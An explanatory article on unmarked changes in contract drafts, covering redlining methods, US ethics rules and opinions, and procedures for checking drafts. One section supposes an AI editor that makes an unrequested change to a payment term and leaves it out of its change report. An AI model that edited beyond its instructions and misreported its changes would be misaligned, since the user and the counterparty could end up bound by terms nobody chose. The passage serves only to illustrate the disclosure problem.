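# Unmarked changes in negotiated contracts: the professional rule and what it asks of AI editing

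## How contract drafts are exchanged and why changes are shown

Parties usually negotiate a written contract by exchanging drafts. One side writes a version, the other revises it and sends it back, and they repeat this until both are ready to sign. By convention, whoever revises the draft shows the other side every change. An *unmarked change* is a difference from the earlier version that the recipient is neither shown nor told about, whether the omission is deliberate or accidental. Most of the law and professional guidance on such changes is American, and most of it assumes that a person did the revising. That assumption is less reliable now that lawyers and businesses also ask AI systems to revise agreements.

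### One draft from first version to signature

Suppose a mill has agreed in principle to supply flour to a bakery, and the mill's lawyer writes the first draft of the contract. The bakery's lawyer reads all of it, since nobody on her side has seen it before, makes her changes and sends it back. *Deal Lingo*, a glossary of terms used mostly by American and British lawyers, calls each pass of the document a "turn" and says the side due to make the next one has "the pen". After the first draft, a turn usually contains a clean copy of the text and a redline showing the changes, plus any comments in the covering email. *Contract Drafting Checklists*, a law professor's working lists, calls for a cover sheet with each new draft that explains any deviations and sets out the open issues.

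It is now the mill's turn to edit the draft. The mill accepts the bakery's shorter delivery period, strikes out a new right to return flour, and leaves the rest alone. The glossary defines language as "settled" when one side has proposed it in a turn and the other has neither changed it in the next turn nor reserved it for later comment. Leaving a clause alone can therefore settle it, without anyone writing "agreed" beside it. A party that edits settled language without any connection to an open issue is "retrading", and it often loses the other side's trust, even when the other side can see the edits.

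The two sides exchange drafts until no issue remains open, and then one side sends a version it proposes as ready to sign. Under the checklists, a lawyer who did not control that version should read it and confirm that it reflects all the changes accurately. Then someone prepares a clean version, both sides sign it, and each keeps a copy as its main evidence of the contract. The signed document has no marked changes, so anyone who later wants to know how it came to differ from an earlier draft has to go back to the earlier files.

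### Tracked changes and comparisons

A *redline* is a copy of a draft that shows insertions and deletions against a *baseline*, which is normally the last version both parties hold. The baseline for the bakery's first turn is the mill's first draft, and for the mill's reply it is the bakery's turn. The *clean copy* is the revised draft with no changes shown. The sender should have accepted every change and removed every comment in it, but an unfinished file can also look clean in Microsoft Word's "No Markup" view, which hides the marks without removing them (described in Microsoft's *Track changes in Word*).

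Lawyers make redlines by tracking changes or by comparing two files. *Tracked changes* are edits that the word processor records while tracking is on. Unless someone has locked tracking with a password, an editor can switch it off. Word then stops marking new edits but keeps the existing underlines and strikethroughs, so a draft with half its edits tracked looks just like one with all of them tracked. Word can also be set to track only one person's changes. For a *comparison*, software lists the differences between two finished files, even if nobody tracked the edits. Microsoft's *Compare document differences using the legal blackline option* explains that Word normally puts the result in a third document and leaves the two source files unchanged.

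These methods can give different results even for a single sentence. The mill's draft reads: "The Mill shall deliver each order within 30 days after the Bakery pays for it." The bakery's lawyer, with tracking on, changes 30 to 20. She switches tracking off to fix some paragraph numbers, forgets to switch it back on, and then changes "pays for" to "places".

| Redline made from | How the sentence appears to the mill |
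|---|---|
| Tracked changes | The Mill shall deliver each order within [deleted: 30] [inserted: 20] days after the Bakery places it. |
| A comparison with the mill's draft | The Mill shall deliver each order within [deleted: 30] [inserted: 20] days after the Bakery [deleted: pays for] [inserted: places] it. |

In the tracked version, the word "places" looks like the mill's own wording. But it is probably the more expensive of the two edits, since the mill may now have to ship flour before it is paid. Lawyers would call it a *material change*, one that could affect a party's rights, duties or decision to sign.

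This can happen without bad faith. Suppose the mill opens the bakery's redline, dislikes the 20 days and clicks "Reject". Word restores the 30 and removes the mark. If the mill then sends the file back, the bakery sees no mark there, although its last proposal is gone. Randall Green, who teaches negotiation at the University of Illinois College of Law, told ACC Docket (2024), the magazine of the Association of Corporate Counsel, that this button and the tracking switch can both lead to a redline that inadvertently omits changes. The article, which is about redlining habits, cites a 2022 poll in which 79 percent of lawyers and contracts professionals had learned to redline on the job, so such slips are unsurprising. It also cites a January 2024 poll in which 92 percent of contracts professionals preferred exchanging commercial redlines as tracked changes in Word to using static PDF files,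 even though tracked changes depend on the switch staying on.

Tracked changes sometimes show more than a comparison does. If the bakery's lawyer deletes a sentence and retypes it word for word, tracked changes show a deletion and an insertion, while a comparison of the text shows nothing. A comparison's results also depend on the baseline. If the mill had compared the bakery's turn with an intermediate file that already contained "places", the software would have found no difference there. Word also lets the user choose what to compare (text, formatting, comments), and it does not show the kinds of differences she leaves out.

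### What a recipient takes from an unmarked passage

A redline saves the recipient from rereading the whole contract. A sixty-page contract that goes through six turns would require 360 pages of close reading if each recipient started again from page one, and most of those pages would be unchanged from the previous turn. With a redline, the recipient can consider the marked passages and treat everything else as text she has already read. The sender knows this, and it is much of the reason for sending a redline. A person who sends one is therefore in effect asserting that every change is marked, even if he writes only "our comments attached" in the email.

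An incomplete redline can therefore leave the recipient worse off than no redline. A mill that gets back a clean copy knows it has to compare the drafts or reread the contract, but a mill that gets back a redline with only nine of ten changes marked has reason to check just those nine. It doesn't respond to the tenth change because it hasn't seen it, and under the convention about settled language, its silence looks like acceptance.

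The same kind of reliance can arise without a redline. In *Making Sneaky Changes to a Contract Before Signing It*, the contract-drafting specialist Ken Adams discusses a dismissed Chanel employee who had to sign a release in return for severance pay. The release covered all claims, "including, but not limited to," claims of discrimination. She retyped that page in the same font and with the same margins, changed "including" to "excluding," and signed. The parties disputed whether she had flagged the edit with a sticky note. Chanel said that it had not noticed the change, and it paid her $14,940. Chanel had reason to think that its own text had come back because the page looked the same. Adams considers it unrealistic to expect parties to search every page of a signed contract for signs of deceit, and he would not let anyone profit from such trickery.

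Several commenters on his post were less sympathetic to Chanel. One, who had once closed nearly 400 deals a year, described reading every contract several times, locking Track Changes with a password, and running a comparison whenever the other side controlled the document. This reader could not see how anyone could argue against diligence in what they sign. That is a fair point about prudence, and the checklists similarly advise recipients to make sure that any redlining is accurate and then read the whole document anyway. It is unclear how many busy recipients do so.

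But Adams and the commenter who criticized him are mostly answering different questions. Adams is concerned with what a sender may do, and the commenter with how a recipient should protect herself. One can consistently think that senders must mark every change and that recipients are foolish to count on it. The two views conflict only when a sender has hidden a change, the recipient has not looked for it, and someone has to bear the loss.

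### Conduct rules, professional standards and contract law

Writers on unmarked changes cite sources that differ greatly in authority, often side by side, so readers can easily mistake a courtesy for a law.

American states have binding conduct rules for lawyers, and a lawyer who breaks one risks discipline, up to the loss of her licence. These rules mostly forbid dishonesty and deceit in general terms, and bar committees issue ethics opinions that help determine whether they apply to a particular unmarked change. In California, these opinions are advisory, according to the State Bar of California's *Ethics Opinions* page, though the state's Supreme Court and Courts of Appeal frequently cite them. *Proposed Formal Opinion Interim No. 11-0002 (Deceitful Conduct)*, which the committee published for comment, covers, among other things, a lawyer who makes a material change in contract language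 and does not alert the other side. The conduct rule and statutes it interprets are binding, so a California lawyer who ignores the opinion risks a court reading them the same way.

Civility standards tend to demand more than the conduct rules but are less binding. In the *Texas Lawyer's Creed*, adopted by the Supreme Court of Texas and the state's Court of Criminal Appeals, the lawyer promises to identify "all changes I have made in documents submitted for review", with no exception for trivial changes. The preamble distinguishes the Creed from the Texas Disciplinary Rules of Professional Conduct, which Texas lawyers must obey regardless. In their order on the Creed, the courts describe its rules as "primarily aspirational". They expect compliance to come first from lawyers' own understanding and willingness, then from peer pressure and public opinion, and only when necessary from the courts'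 existing powers. They also warn lawyers against using the standards to stir up side litigation.

None of this reaches the Chanel employee, who signed for herself, or the owner of the bakery if she edits the draft without a lawyer. Contract law does. Its starting point is the *duty to read*, the rule that a text normally binds a person who signs it after a fair chance to read it. Against that rule a deceived party can set doctrines such as fraud, or can ask for *reformation*, a court order that rewrites a signed document to match what the parties agreed or what one of them represented to the other. (English law calls this rectification.)

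The authorities can lead to different conclusions about the same edit. If the bakery's lawyer practises in Texas and left "places" unmarked through an oversight, she has fallen short of the Creed. A disciplinary charge of dishonesty would be hard to prove, because she did not know the mark was missing. Contract law determines whether the mill must now ship its flour on credit, and her good faith does not settle that question.

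### The AI editor's two readers

An *AI editor* is an AI system that changes a document's text on a user's instruction. The *user* is the person or organisation it works for, here the bakery. The *counterparty*, here the mill, is the other side of the contract and receives the user's draft. Both may come to rely on the AI editor's marking of changes, for different purposes.

Suppose the bakery asks an AI editor to shorten the delivery period from 30 days to 20 and change nothing else. The AI editor returns a revised draft with a *change report*, its account of its edits, which the bakery uses to decide whether the draft is what it asked for. But the AI editor has also changed "pays for" to "places" and left this edit out of the report, so the bakery does not know that its own draft contains a new payment term. The edit to "pays for" is an *unrequested change*, meaning one that the bakery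 did not ask for and that the shorter delivery period does not make necessary.

What the mill learns depends on how the bakery makes its redline. If the bakery forwards tracked changes that omit the same edit as the AI editor's report, neither party will know about it. If the bakery runs a comparison against the mill's last draft and sends the result without studying it, the mill will see the edit and suppose that the bakery wants it, though the bakery never chose it. An AI editor may also report every edit to the bakery, which then sends the mill a redline that leaves one out.

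## Deciding which changes must be shown

American lawyers have no single rule about which changes they must show. Courts and bar committees have described duties ranging from disclosing every change in a document to disclosing only hidden changes in the printed wording of standard forms. The broadest duties are the hardest to enforce, so what a lawyer must mark to protect her licence differs from what she must mark to protect her reputation.

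### Every change

In the Texas Lawyer's Creed, which the Supreme Court of Texas adopted in 1989, lawyers promise to show all changes to "other counsel or parties". A baker who negotiates without a lawyer should therefore get the same marked draft that her lawyer would have got. The preceding promise is not to quarrel over matters of form or style. A lawyer can easily keep both by showing the mill any comma she corrects and letting the mill's own comma corrections pass. The promise to show changes covers "changes I have made", but the lawyer also promises not to knowingly permit a client to do anything that would be improper if she did it herself, so she should not knowingly let her client's edits go unmarked.

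The Creed is old, but the Supreme Court of Texas has since reaffirmed it at the request of the State Bar's leadership. The court's *Order Reaffirming the Texas Lawyer's Creed* (2013) includes a full copy of the text.

The *Standards for Professional Conduct Within the Seventh Federal Judicial Circuit*, which cover the federal courts of Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, use similar words. Lawyers who exchange drafts are to identify "changes from prior drafts" in the draft itself or otherwise bring them explicitly to other counsel's attention. The sentence lacks the Creed's "all", but it also lacks the word "material", so on its face it covers even a corrected comma. It is narrower than the Creed in other respects. It protects other counsel without mentioning parties who have no lawyer, and it presupposes a prior draft. The preamble is about lawyers and judges who take part in proceedings in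 the circuit, so the standard fits a settlement agreement better than a flour contract that is not in litigation.

When a first draft follows an oral deal, the changes to show are its differences from that deal. Under the same standard, the drafter should state the deal accurately and completely, and should not add matters the parties have not agreed on without telling other counsel in writing. If the mill and the bakery agreed orally to 20 days and the mill's first draft says 30, the mill's lawyer should mention the difference.

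Utah has a very similar text. Under the Utah Supreme Court's *Utah Standards of Professionalism and Civility* (2003), which the state's courts still post, lawyers may not include "substantive matters" that haven't been agreed on unless they explicitly advise other counsel. Under the next sentence, they must bring changes from prior drafts to other counsel's attention. The drafters did not repeat "substantive" there, so they probably meant changes of every kind.

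These texts give the recipient of a bad redline little basis for action against the sender. The Seventh Circuit's preamble forbids using the standards as a basis for litigation, sanctions or penalties. The *Final Report of the Committee on Civility of the Seventh Judicial Circuit* (1992) explains why. The greatest concern in comments on the committee's draft was "satellite litigation", meaning side disputes about lawyers' behaviour that delay a case. The committee answered that the preamble removed this risk, and that it wanted lawyers and judges to adopt the values voluntarily. But it recommended that each court consider requiring lawyers to certify, before admission, that they had read the standards and would abide by them. Utah's preamble omits the ban on sanctions but leaves the existing disciplinary codes unchanged. California's civility guidelines follow the older Seventh Circuit approach.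 Under the copy that the Sacramento Superior Court posts, they cannot serve as an independent basis for disciplinary charges or a negligence claim.

### The retyped release in Illinois

*Failure to disclose material alteration of document by lawyer* (1996), Opinion 95-10 of the Illinois State Bar Association (ISBA), concerns a real dispute. A railroad worker had sued his employer over an injury, under the federal statute that allows railroad employees to do so. He also had a possible claim over a second, unrelated injury that he had not reported. The lawyers discussed only the pending claim and settled it orally. The railroad's lawyer then sent a cheque and a general release, which would give up all the worker's claims, and asked that the worker sign the release before anyone cashed the cheque.

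The worker's lawyer had the release retyped so that it covered only the pending claim. The worker signed it, and his lawyer returned it without mentioning the change. The railroad's lawyer noticed and accused him of misconduct.

The ISBA's committee thought the worker's lawyer was free to narrow the document. Defence lawyers had long presented plaintiffs with general releases, but nobody in this case had explicitly agreed to one, so the two sides had never had a meeting of minds about the scope of the settlement. Because the edit substantially changed the document's character, though, the committee thought he had to tell the other lawyer about it.

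Confidentiality did not excuse him, because the committee believed he could have disclosed the change without disclosing the second injury. The committee did not supply the wording, but "the release now covers only the pending claim" would have been enough. A sharp opponent might have wondered why he wanted the change, and by staying silent he denied the railroad the chance to ask.

The committee was more cautious about dishonesty. It thought one could debate whether the silence amounted to fraud, but returning the retyped page with a signature on it appeared "calculated" to make the railroad's lawyer believe that he was getting his own form back. The committee found the Seventh Circuit's standard on drafts instructive, while admitting that the Illinois conduct rules had nothing comparable. The preamble keeps that standard from supporting a sanction, but the committee could still use it as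 evidence of what lawyers expect of each other's drafts. Without some such expectation, the worker's lawyer could not have misled anyone by keeping quiet.

The committee concluded that a lawyer must bring "substantive changes of the sort indicated" to opposing counsel's attention. Failing to do so is at least sharp practice and can be deceit or misrepresentation under the conduct rules. The committee did not address minor changes such as commas. The ISBA's Board of Governors affirmed the opinion in January 2010 as generally consistent with the new 2010 Illinois rules. The opinion does not bind courts or disciplinary agencies, though the ISBA notes that they often consider such opinions.

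### The altered form in Nassau County

A Long Island lawyer who handled house sales routinely sent other lawyers a standard printed contract of sale with the names and details filled in. He asked his local bar association whether he could delete some of the printed wording, add his own terms, and send the contract without pointing out the changes.

The Nassau County Bar Association's *Use of altered “form” or boilerplate documents* (Opinion 2015-2) concludes that a lawyer may not make unmarked changes to a standard form if the recipient could mistake the new language for the old. Doing so violates Rule 8.4(c), New York's prohibition on dishonesty, fraud, deceit and misrepresentation. The association's committee accepted that the recipient's lawyer has a duty to read every provision, but not that this duty permits the sender to hide changes. A word processor can make new text look almost exactly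 like printed text, so the recipient could find the change only by checking the contract word for word against the standard form. The committee also worried that allowing such changes would lead lawyers to compete to plant more of them, in a "war of the forms".

The opinion also has broad exceptions. An alteration that is immaterial, negligent or merely bad form does not violate Rule 8.4(c), although it may raise other problems, such as incompetence. A lawyer has no duty to point out a change that is noticeable or that falls outside form or boilerplate text. The committee wanted lawyers to be honest, but "not necessarily with complete transparency".

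This is the narrowest of the four statements, but it covers a case that the Seventh Circuit's standard may miss. The house seller's lawyer sends the first draft, so there is no earlier draft to compare it with. The baseline is a published form that both lawyers know well enough to skim. The baseline is usually the last draft, but it can be any text that the recipient reasonably believes is in front of her.

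The exception for text outside a form is harder to defend. It makes sense for a first draft that one side has written from scratch, because the other side's lawyer will expect to read all of it. But by the sixth round of negotiation, she knows page 40 about as well as any printed form and has as little reason to reread it. Taken literally, the exception would excuse a hidden edit on that page because the parties wrote it themselves. The committee was answering a question about forms, but a lawyer would be unwise to rely on the exception for page 40, because the committee's reasoning, that the recipient cannot see the change without checking word for word, applies equally there.

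### How Rules 4.1 and 8.4(c) reach silence

Discipline depends on the conduct rules. The American Bar Association publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, but they bind a lawyer only in the version her state has adopted. Duhl (2010) writes in *The Ethics of Contract Drafting* that the rules restrict drafting only in limited ways because they were written with adversaries before a neutral tribunal in mind, not deal-making. The two rules that matter most for unmarked changes, 4.1 and 8.4(c), do not mention drafts.

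Rule 4.1(a) forbids a lawyer who represents a client from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to someone else. According to the official comment, in the version published by the Washington Courts (1985), a lawyer generally has no affirmative duty to inform an opposing party of relevant facts. The bakery's lawyer, for example, does not have to tell the mill that a rival has quoted a higher price. But the comment treats omissions as misrepresentations when they are "the equivalent of affirmative false statements".

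An incomplete redline is a good candidate, because anyone who sends a redline in effect asserts that it is complete. If the bakery's lawyer knows that hers is not, she has conveyed something false by leaving something out. Her silence about the rival's price is different, because she never led the mill to believe anything about it. The worker's lawyer in Illinois sent no redline, but he conveyed much the same thing by returning what looked like the railroad's own document.

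To break Rule 4.1(a), a lawyer must also know about the omission. The Model Rules define "knowingly" as actual knowledge, which a tribunal may infer from the circumstances. A lawyer who forgot to switch tracking back on has therefore not broken the rule by sending the draft. California's Formal Opinion 2013-189 addresses what she must do once she notices.

The fact must also be material, a term that neither Rule 4.1 nor its comments define. A changed payment date would surely qualify. Duhl cites two commentators who consider silence about a last-minute material alteration a false statement of material fact if the lawyer knows that the other party would not agree to the change. The text of the rule does not obviously go that far.

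Rule 4.1(b) applies to deception by the client. Under the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Truthfulness in Statements to Others* (1985), a lawyer may not knowingly stay silent about a material fact if the silence would help a client commit a crime or fraud, unless the confidentiality rule forbids disclosure. Suppose the owner of the bakery changes a price in the final draft, hides the edit, and asks her lawyer to send the file. If the lawyer knows about the edit and it is fraudulent, he may not stay silent about it, subject to the same confidentiality exception.

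States have altered the rule in ways that matter here:

- Maryland's duty to disclose applies even to confidential information, as the Maryland State Bar Association's *Ethical Considerations When Drafting and Negotiating Contracts* points out.
- In the Minnesota Court Rules' *Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct*, Rule 4.1 has no "material" in it. A Minnesota lawyer may not knowingly make any false statement of fact, and on that wording a knowingly false "all changes marked" is a violation however small the missing change.
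- Texas keeps the word. Under the State Bar of Texas' *Texas Disciplinary Rules of Professional Conduct* (1989), Rule 4.01 applies only to material facts. A Texas lawyer can therefore breach the Creed by leaving out a comma and still comply with the rule that puts her licence at risk.

Rule 8.4(c) is wider. It makes it professional misconduct to engage in "dishonesty, fraud, deceit or misrepresentation", whether or not the lawyer makes a statement. Duhl quotes another commentator, who says that a lawyer can violate the rule by concealing information, even if she misleads no one and causes no harm. The commentator adds that the rule has no materiality requirement, although courts occasionally read one in.

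The Nassau committee seems to have read a materiality requirement into the rule when it excused immaterial alterations. The disagreement over this requirement probably matters less than it appears to. Lawyers rarely bother to hide a change they think is trivial, and a lawyer who hides a change gives a disciplinary panel some evidence that she thought it mattered.

Breaking these rules can lead to disbarment. In *Attorney Grievance Commission v. Shauntese Curry Trye* (2015), Judge McDonald recounted how a Maryland lawyer altered the agreed settlement papers in her own divorce before her husband signed them. She changed shared physical custody of their child to primary physical custody for herself. Maryland's highest court disbarred her, but the case also involved false statements to lenders and to a court, so it is unclear what sanction she would have received for the altered papers alone.

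It is less settled whether an unmarked edit in an ordinary negotiation is misconduct. Duhl found no authority on lawyers who had been marking their changes and then left a material one unmarked, and he calls this only "arguably" dishonest under Rule 8.4(c). The argument is good, and the Illinois committee reached a similar result without relying on any practice of marking changes. But a lawyer who uses it in a complaint will have to prove what the sender knew.

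### All changes or only material ones

Even if discipline mostly depends on whether a change is material, the best reason to show other changes too is that the sender is a poor judge of what matters to the other side. Suppose the contract requires the mill to deliver flour "to the rear entrance of the Bakery", and the mill's lawyer shortens this to "to the Bakery". He thinks he has only cut four unnecessary words, but the baker worries that forty sacks will be left on the pavement at five in the morning. Whether a change could affect her rights or her decision to sign depends on facts about her business that he doesn't have.

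There is some evidence that lawyers are bad at the legal side of the judgment too. Hope Todd, in a column for the D.C. Bar, describes a study of how lawyers apply Rule 4.1 in a negotiation. Many respondents failed to identify a material fact, and many failed to recognise that an omission could be a misrepresentation. The study was not about redlines, and picking out a changed term may be easier than the problem the respondents faced. Still, a rule that requires the sender to sort changes by materiality relies on a skill that many of these lawyers lacked, and the sender has an interest in the result.

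Second, if the sender marks only the changes he considers material, an unmarked page means only that he considered any changes to it unimportant, so a careful recipient has to read it again. Filtering by materiality therefore spares her a few trivial marks but defeats most of the purpose of a redline. She also cannot check the sender's judgment, because she does not know which changes he left unmarked.

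Leaving even a harmless change unmarked can do damage. A recipient who finds one unmarked comma may reasonably wonder what else was changed. Adams Drafting's *The Bad Things That Can Happen When You're Sneaky*, a post about a seminar for Utah lawyers, puts delay, confusion and rancour first among the consequences of sneaky drafting, which includes last-minute unmarked changes. An innocent omission can look just like a sneaky one to the other party.

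One argument for showing only material changes is that trivial ones use up the recipient's attention. Suppose the bakery gets back a redline with 140 marks, of which 139 change spacing, punctuation or capital letters and one turns a duty to replace damp flour into an option. The mill has shown every change, but the bakery may still miss the only one that will cost it money. A lawyer who has read trivial marks for an hour will read the next one less carefully. Zacks, in *Contract Review*, argues that cognitive bias and situational pressure, such as time pressure, affect how lawyers review contracts, and that a drafter may be able to use this to her client's advantage. On that view, a sender could comply with the Texas Creed and still exploit the reader.

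This is a serious objection to sending a redline alone, but it doesn't show that the sender should leave out the trivial marks. He can keep all 140 and write in the covering email that clause 12 now makes replacement optional and that the other edits are typographical. The recipient then knows where to look first, and she can still check whether he was right about the rest. If he leaves out the other 139 marks, she has to take his word that those edits are typographical. The Seventh Circuit's standard allows such a note, since lawyers may identify changes in the draft or bring them to other counsel's attention in another way.

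The argument for a materiality threshold is stronger in discipline. If every missed comma could support a complaint, lawyers would use complaints against each other, and the satellite disputes that worried commentators in the Seventh Circuit would follow. Requiring knowledge would stop some of those complaints but not all, because an opponent can always allege that the omission was deliberate. It is consistent to want lawyers to show every change and to want bar authorities to pursue only knowing concealment of material ones. Texas has roughly this arrangement, with "all changes" in the Creed and "material fact" in Rule 4.01.

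### Four edits

The table applies the four statements to edits a lawyer might make. "Show" means the statement calls for disclosure, whatever the penalty for ignoring it.

| Edit | Texas | Seventh Circuit | Illinois | Nassau County |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A corrected comma that leaves the meaning alone | Show | Show | No duty stated | No duty |
| A renumbered clause, with every cross-reference still correct | Show | Show | No duty stated | No duty |
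| "Shall" changed to "may" in a negotiated clause | Show | Show | Show | No duty on the literal wording |
| A standard form rewritten in matching type and sent as a first draft | Show | Unclear, as there is no prior draft | Show, by the same reasoning | Show |

Even an added comma can be a material change. Suppose a contract says, "The Mill shall pay the freight on white flour, rye flour and wholemeal flour ordered before noon." The noon deadline could well apply only to the wholemeal. With a comma after "wholemeal flour", the deadline seems to cover all three, so the bakery may have to pay the freight on white flour that it orders in the afternoon. A lawyer who added that comma because the sentence looked better with it would not think the change material, so he would not mark it under a rule that requires marking only material changes. The example suggests that the sender should not decide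 which commas are safe to leave unmarked, even if most of them are.

Renumbering is similar, except that the harm usually appears elsewhere in the document. The mill's lawyer deletes clause 7, and the old clause 8, on confidentiality, becomes the new clause 7. Clause 15 limits each side's liability "except for breach of clause 8". If he typed that reference by hand and forgot to update it, the exception now covers the old clause 9, perhaps the delivery schedule, and liability for a breach of confidence is now limited. The wording of clause 15 hasn't changed, so a comparison may show nothing there. One sentence explaining that clause 7 has been deleted and the later clauses have moved up is more useful to the bakery than thirty marked clause numbers, because it alerts the bakery's lawyer to check the references.

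Changing "shall" to "may" is the clearest case for disclosure. If "The Mill shall replace damp flour" becomes "The Mill may replace damp flour," the bakery loses its right to a replacement and has nothing to enforce if the mill refuses. Any sensible account of materiality covers this change, and a lawyer who knowingly left it off a redline would risk discipline under both Rule 4.1(a) and Rule 8.4(c). The odd result in the table comes from the Nassau committee's exception for text outside standard forms, and it is a good reason not to extend that exception to later drafts. Because the edit is so small, a recipient who skims for long insertions and struck-out paragraphs will miss it, so it belongs in the covering note as well as in the redline.

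If the mill's lawyer replaces three-quarters of a trade association's standard contract, a redline against the published form will be mostly red, and hardly anyone will learn much from it. He could send the redline anyway, for the record, and say plainly that the other side should read the contract as a new document. He could also drop the association's name and layout, so that nobody takes it for the standard text. On the Nassau committee's reasoning this would probably be enough, because a change that the reader can't help noticing doesn't deceive her. A lawyer is more likely to deceive her if he keeps the familiar heading and typeface and rewrites two lines on page 9.

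Some publishers of forms set their own rule instead of relying on professional ethics. BIMCO, an international shipping association, prints a notice on its contract for hiring chemical tankers, the *BIMCHEMTIME 2005 Time Charter Party* (2005), that requires any insertion or deletion to be clearly visible. If someone modifies the printed text in a way that is not clearly visible, the original BIMCO text applies, so under the notice a shipowner gains nothing by hiding a change. The notice makes no exception for small changes, so nobody has to argue about whether an edit was material or what the person who made it intended.

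## Marking a revised draft and checking one that comes back

A sender may forget some of his own edits, and colleagues may make others with change tracking off. To show every change, he should compare the finished file with the version the other side last saw. The recipient should run her own comparison when the draft arrives.

### A liability cap that changed without a mark

Suppose the mill hires a haulier to deliver its flour for $40,000 a month. The mill's draft caps the haulier's liability at 12 months' fees, or $480,000. The haulier's lawyer makes 13 edits with Word set to track only her own changes. The haulier's finance director then opens the file, changes "12 months' fees" to "3 months' fees" and saves it without telling her. Word doesn't track his edit, so the new $120,000 cap looks like the mill's own wording.

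The tracked copy shows 13 changes, counting a deleted word and its replacement as one. A comparison of the same file with the mill's draft shows 14. Suppose the mill relies on the tracked copy and signs, and a dirty lorry later ruins $300,000 worth of flour. The mill could have recovered the whole loss from the haulier under its own draft, but it can recover only $120,000 under the signed text.

Mondaq's *10 tips for effectively redlining commercial contracts during negotiations* advises negotiators to select Track Changes and never to make a change the other party cannot see. The haulier's lawyer did select it, but she was not the only person editing. A practitioner who commented on Adams's post *Document-Comparison Etiquette* was worried about the same problem, and so usually enters every change personally when managing a draft and does not forward a file that the client has edited.

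### The sender's procedure

1. Fix the baseline. Before editing, save an untouched copy of the last version that both sides hold, with its date in the file name, and work in a second copy. Hunter and Herbert (2024), in *Avoid the Bloodbath*, a memo for a seminar of in-house lawyers, advise keeping a record of versions and being clear about who controls the document, inside the organisation as well as outside it.

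2. Edit, and list the intended edits along the way. The list can be as rough as "20 days; new clause 9; exclusivity out". Anyone else who touches the file adds to the same list. Tracking can stay on for the benefit of the sender's own side.

3. Compare the finished file with the baseline. Word's Compare command, on the Review tab, asks for an original document, which is the baseline, and a revised one. If the sender mixes them up, his insertions will appear as deletions. If either file contains tracked changes, Word offers to accept them and then compare, as Microsoft explains. The haulier's half-tracked file would therefore still produce all 14 changes.

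4. Check each mark against the list, and each item on the list against the marks. A mark with no matching item is an accident or somebody else's edit. An item with no matching mark is an edit that nobody made, or one that the comparison missed.

5. Send the clean copy and the redline, with a short note that names the baseline.

The haulier's lawyer would find the lower cap at the fourth step, because it isn't on her list. The comparison doesn't show whether the haulier wants it, so she has to ask. If the finance director meant it as a proposal, she adds it to the list and the note. If he was only trying out a figure, she restores the 12 months. Had she forwarded the comparison without reading it, she would have made a demand of the mill that her client may never have decided to make.

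She could write: "I attach a clean copy and a redline against your draft of 3 March. Please look in particular at clause 11, where we propose a lower liability cap. The redline does not show changes to font or spacing." The note identifies the draft by date because "your last draft" can mean two different files when emails have crossed.

*Redlining in Microsoft Word 365* (Mitchell, 2021) describes sending both the clean copy and the comparison as common courtesy. Including the clean copy is also practical, because some specialist comparison programs produce permanent marks, which the recipient cannot accept to get at the text underneath. One commenter on Adams's post found it especially frustrating when the other side edited the comparison instead of the clean copy.

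For a public tender, Colorado's transport department (CDOT) supplied a clean and a tracked version of each document that had changed, along with a log of the edits (*2021-11-12 Request for Proposals (RFP) Addendum 1 DRAFT*, 2021). It also pointed out that a few exhibits were new and had no tracked version. Without that note, a bidder who found an exhibit with no marks would have had reason to think that nothing in it had changed.

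### Tracked changes or a comparison

Hunter and Herbert say that tracked changes let a reader accept some edits and reject others but can be hard to see on a phone. They think comparison software keeps changes consistent throughout the document but makes disagreements over them harder to manage. Word's own comparison tool reduces that difficulty because it shows the differences as tracked changes, which the recipient can accept or reject one at a time.

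A comparison can also remove information the sender wants to keep private. An in-house lawyer among Adams's commenters runs one on his finished drafts so the other side cannot see who made each edit or when. Other negotiators want that history. One leaves disputed language in its original markup, with a colour for each author, so both sides can see where a proposal came from.

In most negotiations it makes sense to track changes while editing, then create the redline by comparing the drafts at the end. The tracked changes show the sender's own team who changed what, and the comparison catches any edits that tracking missed.

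Several of Adams's commenters preferred to compare drafts in a specialist program, DeltaView (later Workshare), because Word sometimes marked a whole paragraph as replaced when only a word or two had changed. Another had used DeltaView and gone back to Word. Some of these comments discuss Word 2007 and Word 2010, so they are weak evidence about current versions.

### Changes since the last draft or since the first

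Adams wrote his post because a reader had complained that other parties rejected some of his tracked changes and sent back a markup that didn't show the rejections. He thought this misleading. One commenter disagreed, arguing that a person who proposed a change knows what he proposed and can see that it is gone.

Suppose the mill's first draft allows the mill 30 days to deliver and the bakery 10 days to report damaged flour. The bakery proposes 20 days for delivery and 15 for reporting damage. The mill refuses the 20 days and agrees to the 15. How the mill shows its reply determines what the bakery sees.

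| How the mill shows its reply | Delivery period (proposal refused) | Damage reports (proposal accepted) |
|---|---|---|
| It clicks Reject and Accept in the tracked file | No mark | No mark |
| It compares its reply with the bakery's turn | [deleted: 20] [inserted: 30] | No mark |
| It compares its reply with its own first draft | No mark | [deleted: 10] [inserted: 15] |

With the tracked file, an unmarked number can mean that the mill accepted the bakery's proposal or that it rejected it, and the bakery has to check its own proposal to find out. This is a nuisance when there are forty proposals rather than two, especially if the mill took a month to answer. With either comparison, the bakery can tell from the page alone, provided it knows which draft was the baseline. One commenter therefore did not much care which draft the sender used, as long as the redline clearly identified it.

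The bakery's turn is the better default. The marks then show only the mill's changes to what the bakery sent, which are the points that still need discussion. But another commenter compares each new draft with the last one *he* distributed, and says most practitioners he knows do the same.

A sender who prefers to work in the tracked file can get the result in the second row by accepting the other side's proposal and then deleting it with tracking on, so that the refusal appears as a deletion. One negotiator called this "just silly" and too slow, and a comparison is quicker on a long contract.

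An additional redline against the first draft is useful for a director or an insurer who has not followed each round. If several parties have commented on different versions, the sender may need several redlines. One of Adams's commenters makes a separate comparison for a party that last reviewed an earlier draft, so that everyone sees the changes against a version they have read.

### Moved text, tables and formatting

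Microsoft says that Word tracks moved text by default and can mark it differently from deleted or added text, but Word does not do this reliably. In *Track changes in Word tracks a 'move' as an 'insert' and 'delete'* (2017), a thread on Microsoft's user forum, an editor who tested the feature concluded that Word recorded a move only if she had altered nothing else in the sentence. Adams's commenters report a similar problem with Word's comparisons, which show moved wording as new.

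A redline can hide a small edit inside a moved clause. Suppose the mill's lawyer moves the clause on damp flour from page 4 to page 19 and also changes "shall replace" to "may replace". The redline shows one clause struck out and another inserted. Every word of the inserted clause is underlined, so "may" does not stand out, and a reader who recognises the clause will probably assume that it has only moved. The lawyer should mention both the move and the new word in his note. He could also compare just the old and new versions of the clause and paste in the result.

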